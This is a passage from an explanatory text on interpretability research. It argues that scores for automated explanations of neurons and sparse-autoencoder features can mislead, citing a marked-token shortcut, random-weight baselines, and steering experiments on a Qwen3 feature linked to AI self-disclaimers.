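| Rules and examples fail, but a classifier works | Many weak cues, or a signal that readers don't notice | Inspect the classifier and count the cues |
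| Rules, examples and the classifier all fail, but the cluster recurs | Too little data, or a pattern that requires access to the model | Add data, or give the judge the model's probabilities |
| The members change when the clustering is repeated | An unstable clustering | Describe only the members that stay together |
| The cluster recurs, but crossing its boundary has no special effect on the output | A cut that the model doesn't use for this task | Try other outputs, other layers and coarser clusters |

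Several causes in the table can apply at once. A polysemantic cluster may also have an unstable boundary, and a weak judge may hide both problems. The planted clusters are a sensible place to start, because if the judge or proposer fails on them, the other results are hard to interpret. A researcher would have to rule out every other cause in the table before claiming that no words exist for a cluster.

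### Why a high score proves little either

A rule's score can understate or overstate how good the rule is. Chen examined the stored results of a test in which a language model sees an explanation and a text with some tokens marked, and decides whether the marked tokens fit the explanation. In 91.3% of the activating examples, the strongest activation was on the middle token of 17, so that token was usually marked. It was almost never marked in the non-activating examples.

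A rule that ignores the explanation and answers yes whenever the middle token is marked had a balanced accuracy of 97.9%, compared with 83.8% for the language models. Neuronpedia hadn't stored the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from its code. If the marks on the non-activating examples were random, the rule would score 88.0%. Chen found no sign that the language models used this shortcut, but very few examples could have revealed it. A fairer test replaces the explanation with another feature's. On ordinary text, one scoring model's predictions had a correlation of 0.331 with the real activations when it was given the right explanations and 0.013 when it was given shuffled ones.

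There are similar doubts about the first large set of written explanations. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* retested 300 high-scoring GPT-2 XL neurons from that set and found an average F1 of 0.56, compared with zero for randomly assigned explanations, so the explanations were clearly informative. But the correlation between the original score and the F1 was −0.1, so among these neurons a higher score did not indicate a better explanation. The weak correlation is partly to be expected, because the study included only neurons from the top of the score range.

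The choice of score adds to the problem. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* tested 18 measures, and only five, not including balanced accuracy, reliably fell both when a label was too broad and when it was too narrow.

An accurate description may still be of something the model never learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of these models with random weights. For each SAE, Llama 3.1 70B explained 100 features and judged the explanations using the test with marked tokens. In many settings, especially with the larger models, features of the random models scored about as well as those of the trained ones. Scores were close to chance in a control where a word had a different random input vector each time it occurred.

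A random network can produce describable features because it responds to the same word the same way each time. Many of its features fired on only one or a few different tokens, which made them easy to describe. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, which suggests they were more abstract. A researcher who keeps only the highest-scoring features could therefore end up with the simplest ones. Running the same procedure on a randomized copy of the model shows what score to expect without any learning.

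An accurate description of when a feature is active may also give little information about what it does. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) studied a feature of Qwen3-1.7B, a small chat model. The feature was most active on disclaimers in which the model says that it is an AI without feelings. If the feature caused these disclaimers, strengthening it should produce more of them. The researchers added different amounts of the feature's output vector to the model's activations while it answered questions about itself, and collected 96 answers for each amount.

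| Amount added | −1,000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |

Strengthening the feature made disclaimers rarer. At +500, the model often wrote in the voice of a contemplative philosopher instead. But only 12 of the 96 answers at that setting were free of heavy repetition, so some of the change may reflect damage to the model. The result was cleaner for a feature with a similar label in Gemma-2-2B, where 88.9% of answers at −200 were free of heavy repetition. At that setting, disclaimers fell from 97.2% to 61.1% of answers, and answers in which the model spoke as "we" rose from 5.6% to 100%.

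These few selected cases show that a label can describe when a feature is active and still lead to a wrong prediction about what happens when someone strengthens it. A search through the 50 Qwen features most closely tied to this kind of answer found no other coherent switch.

A feature can also matter even if suppressing it alone has no visible effect. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen suppressed three related Qwen features one at a time, and the model could still write a recipe or explain how to change a tyre. When they suppressed all three together by the same amount, 7 of 72 answers contained meaningless codes in place of content. Random changes that distorted the activations about as much produced such codes in only 6 of 2,400 answers. Testing each feature alone would have suggested that none mattered for these tasks, probably because the other two could compensate for the suppressed one.
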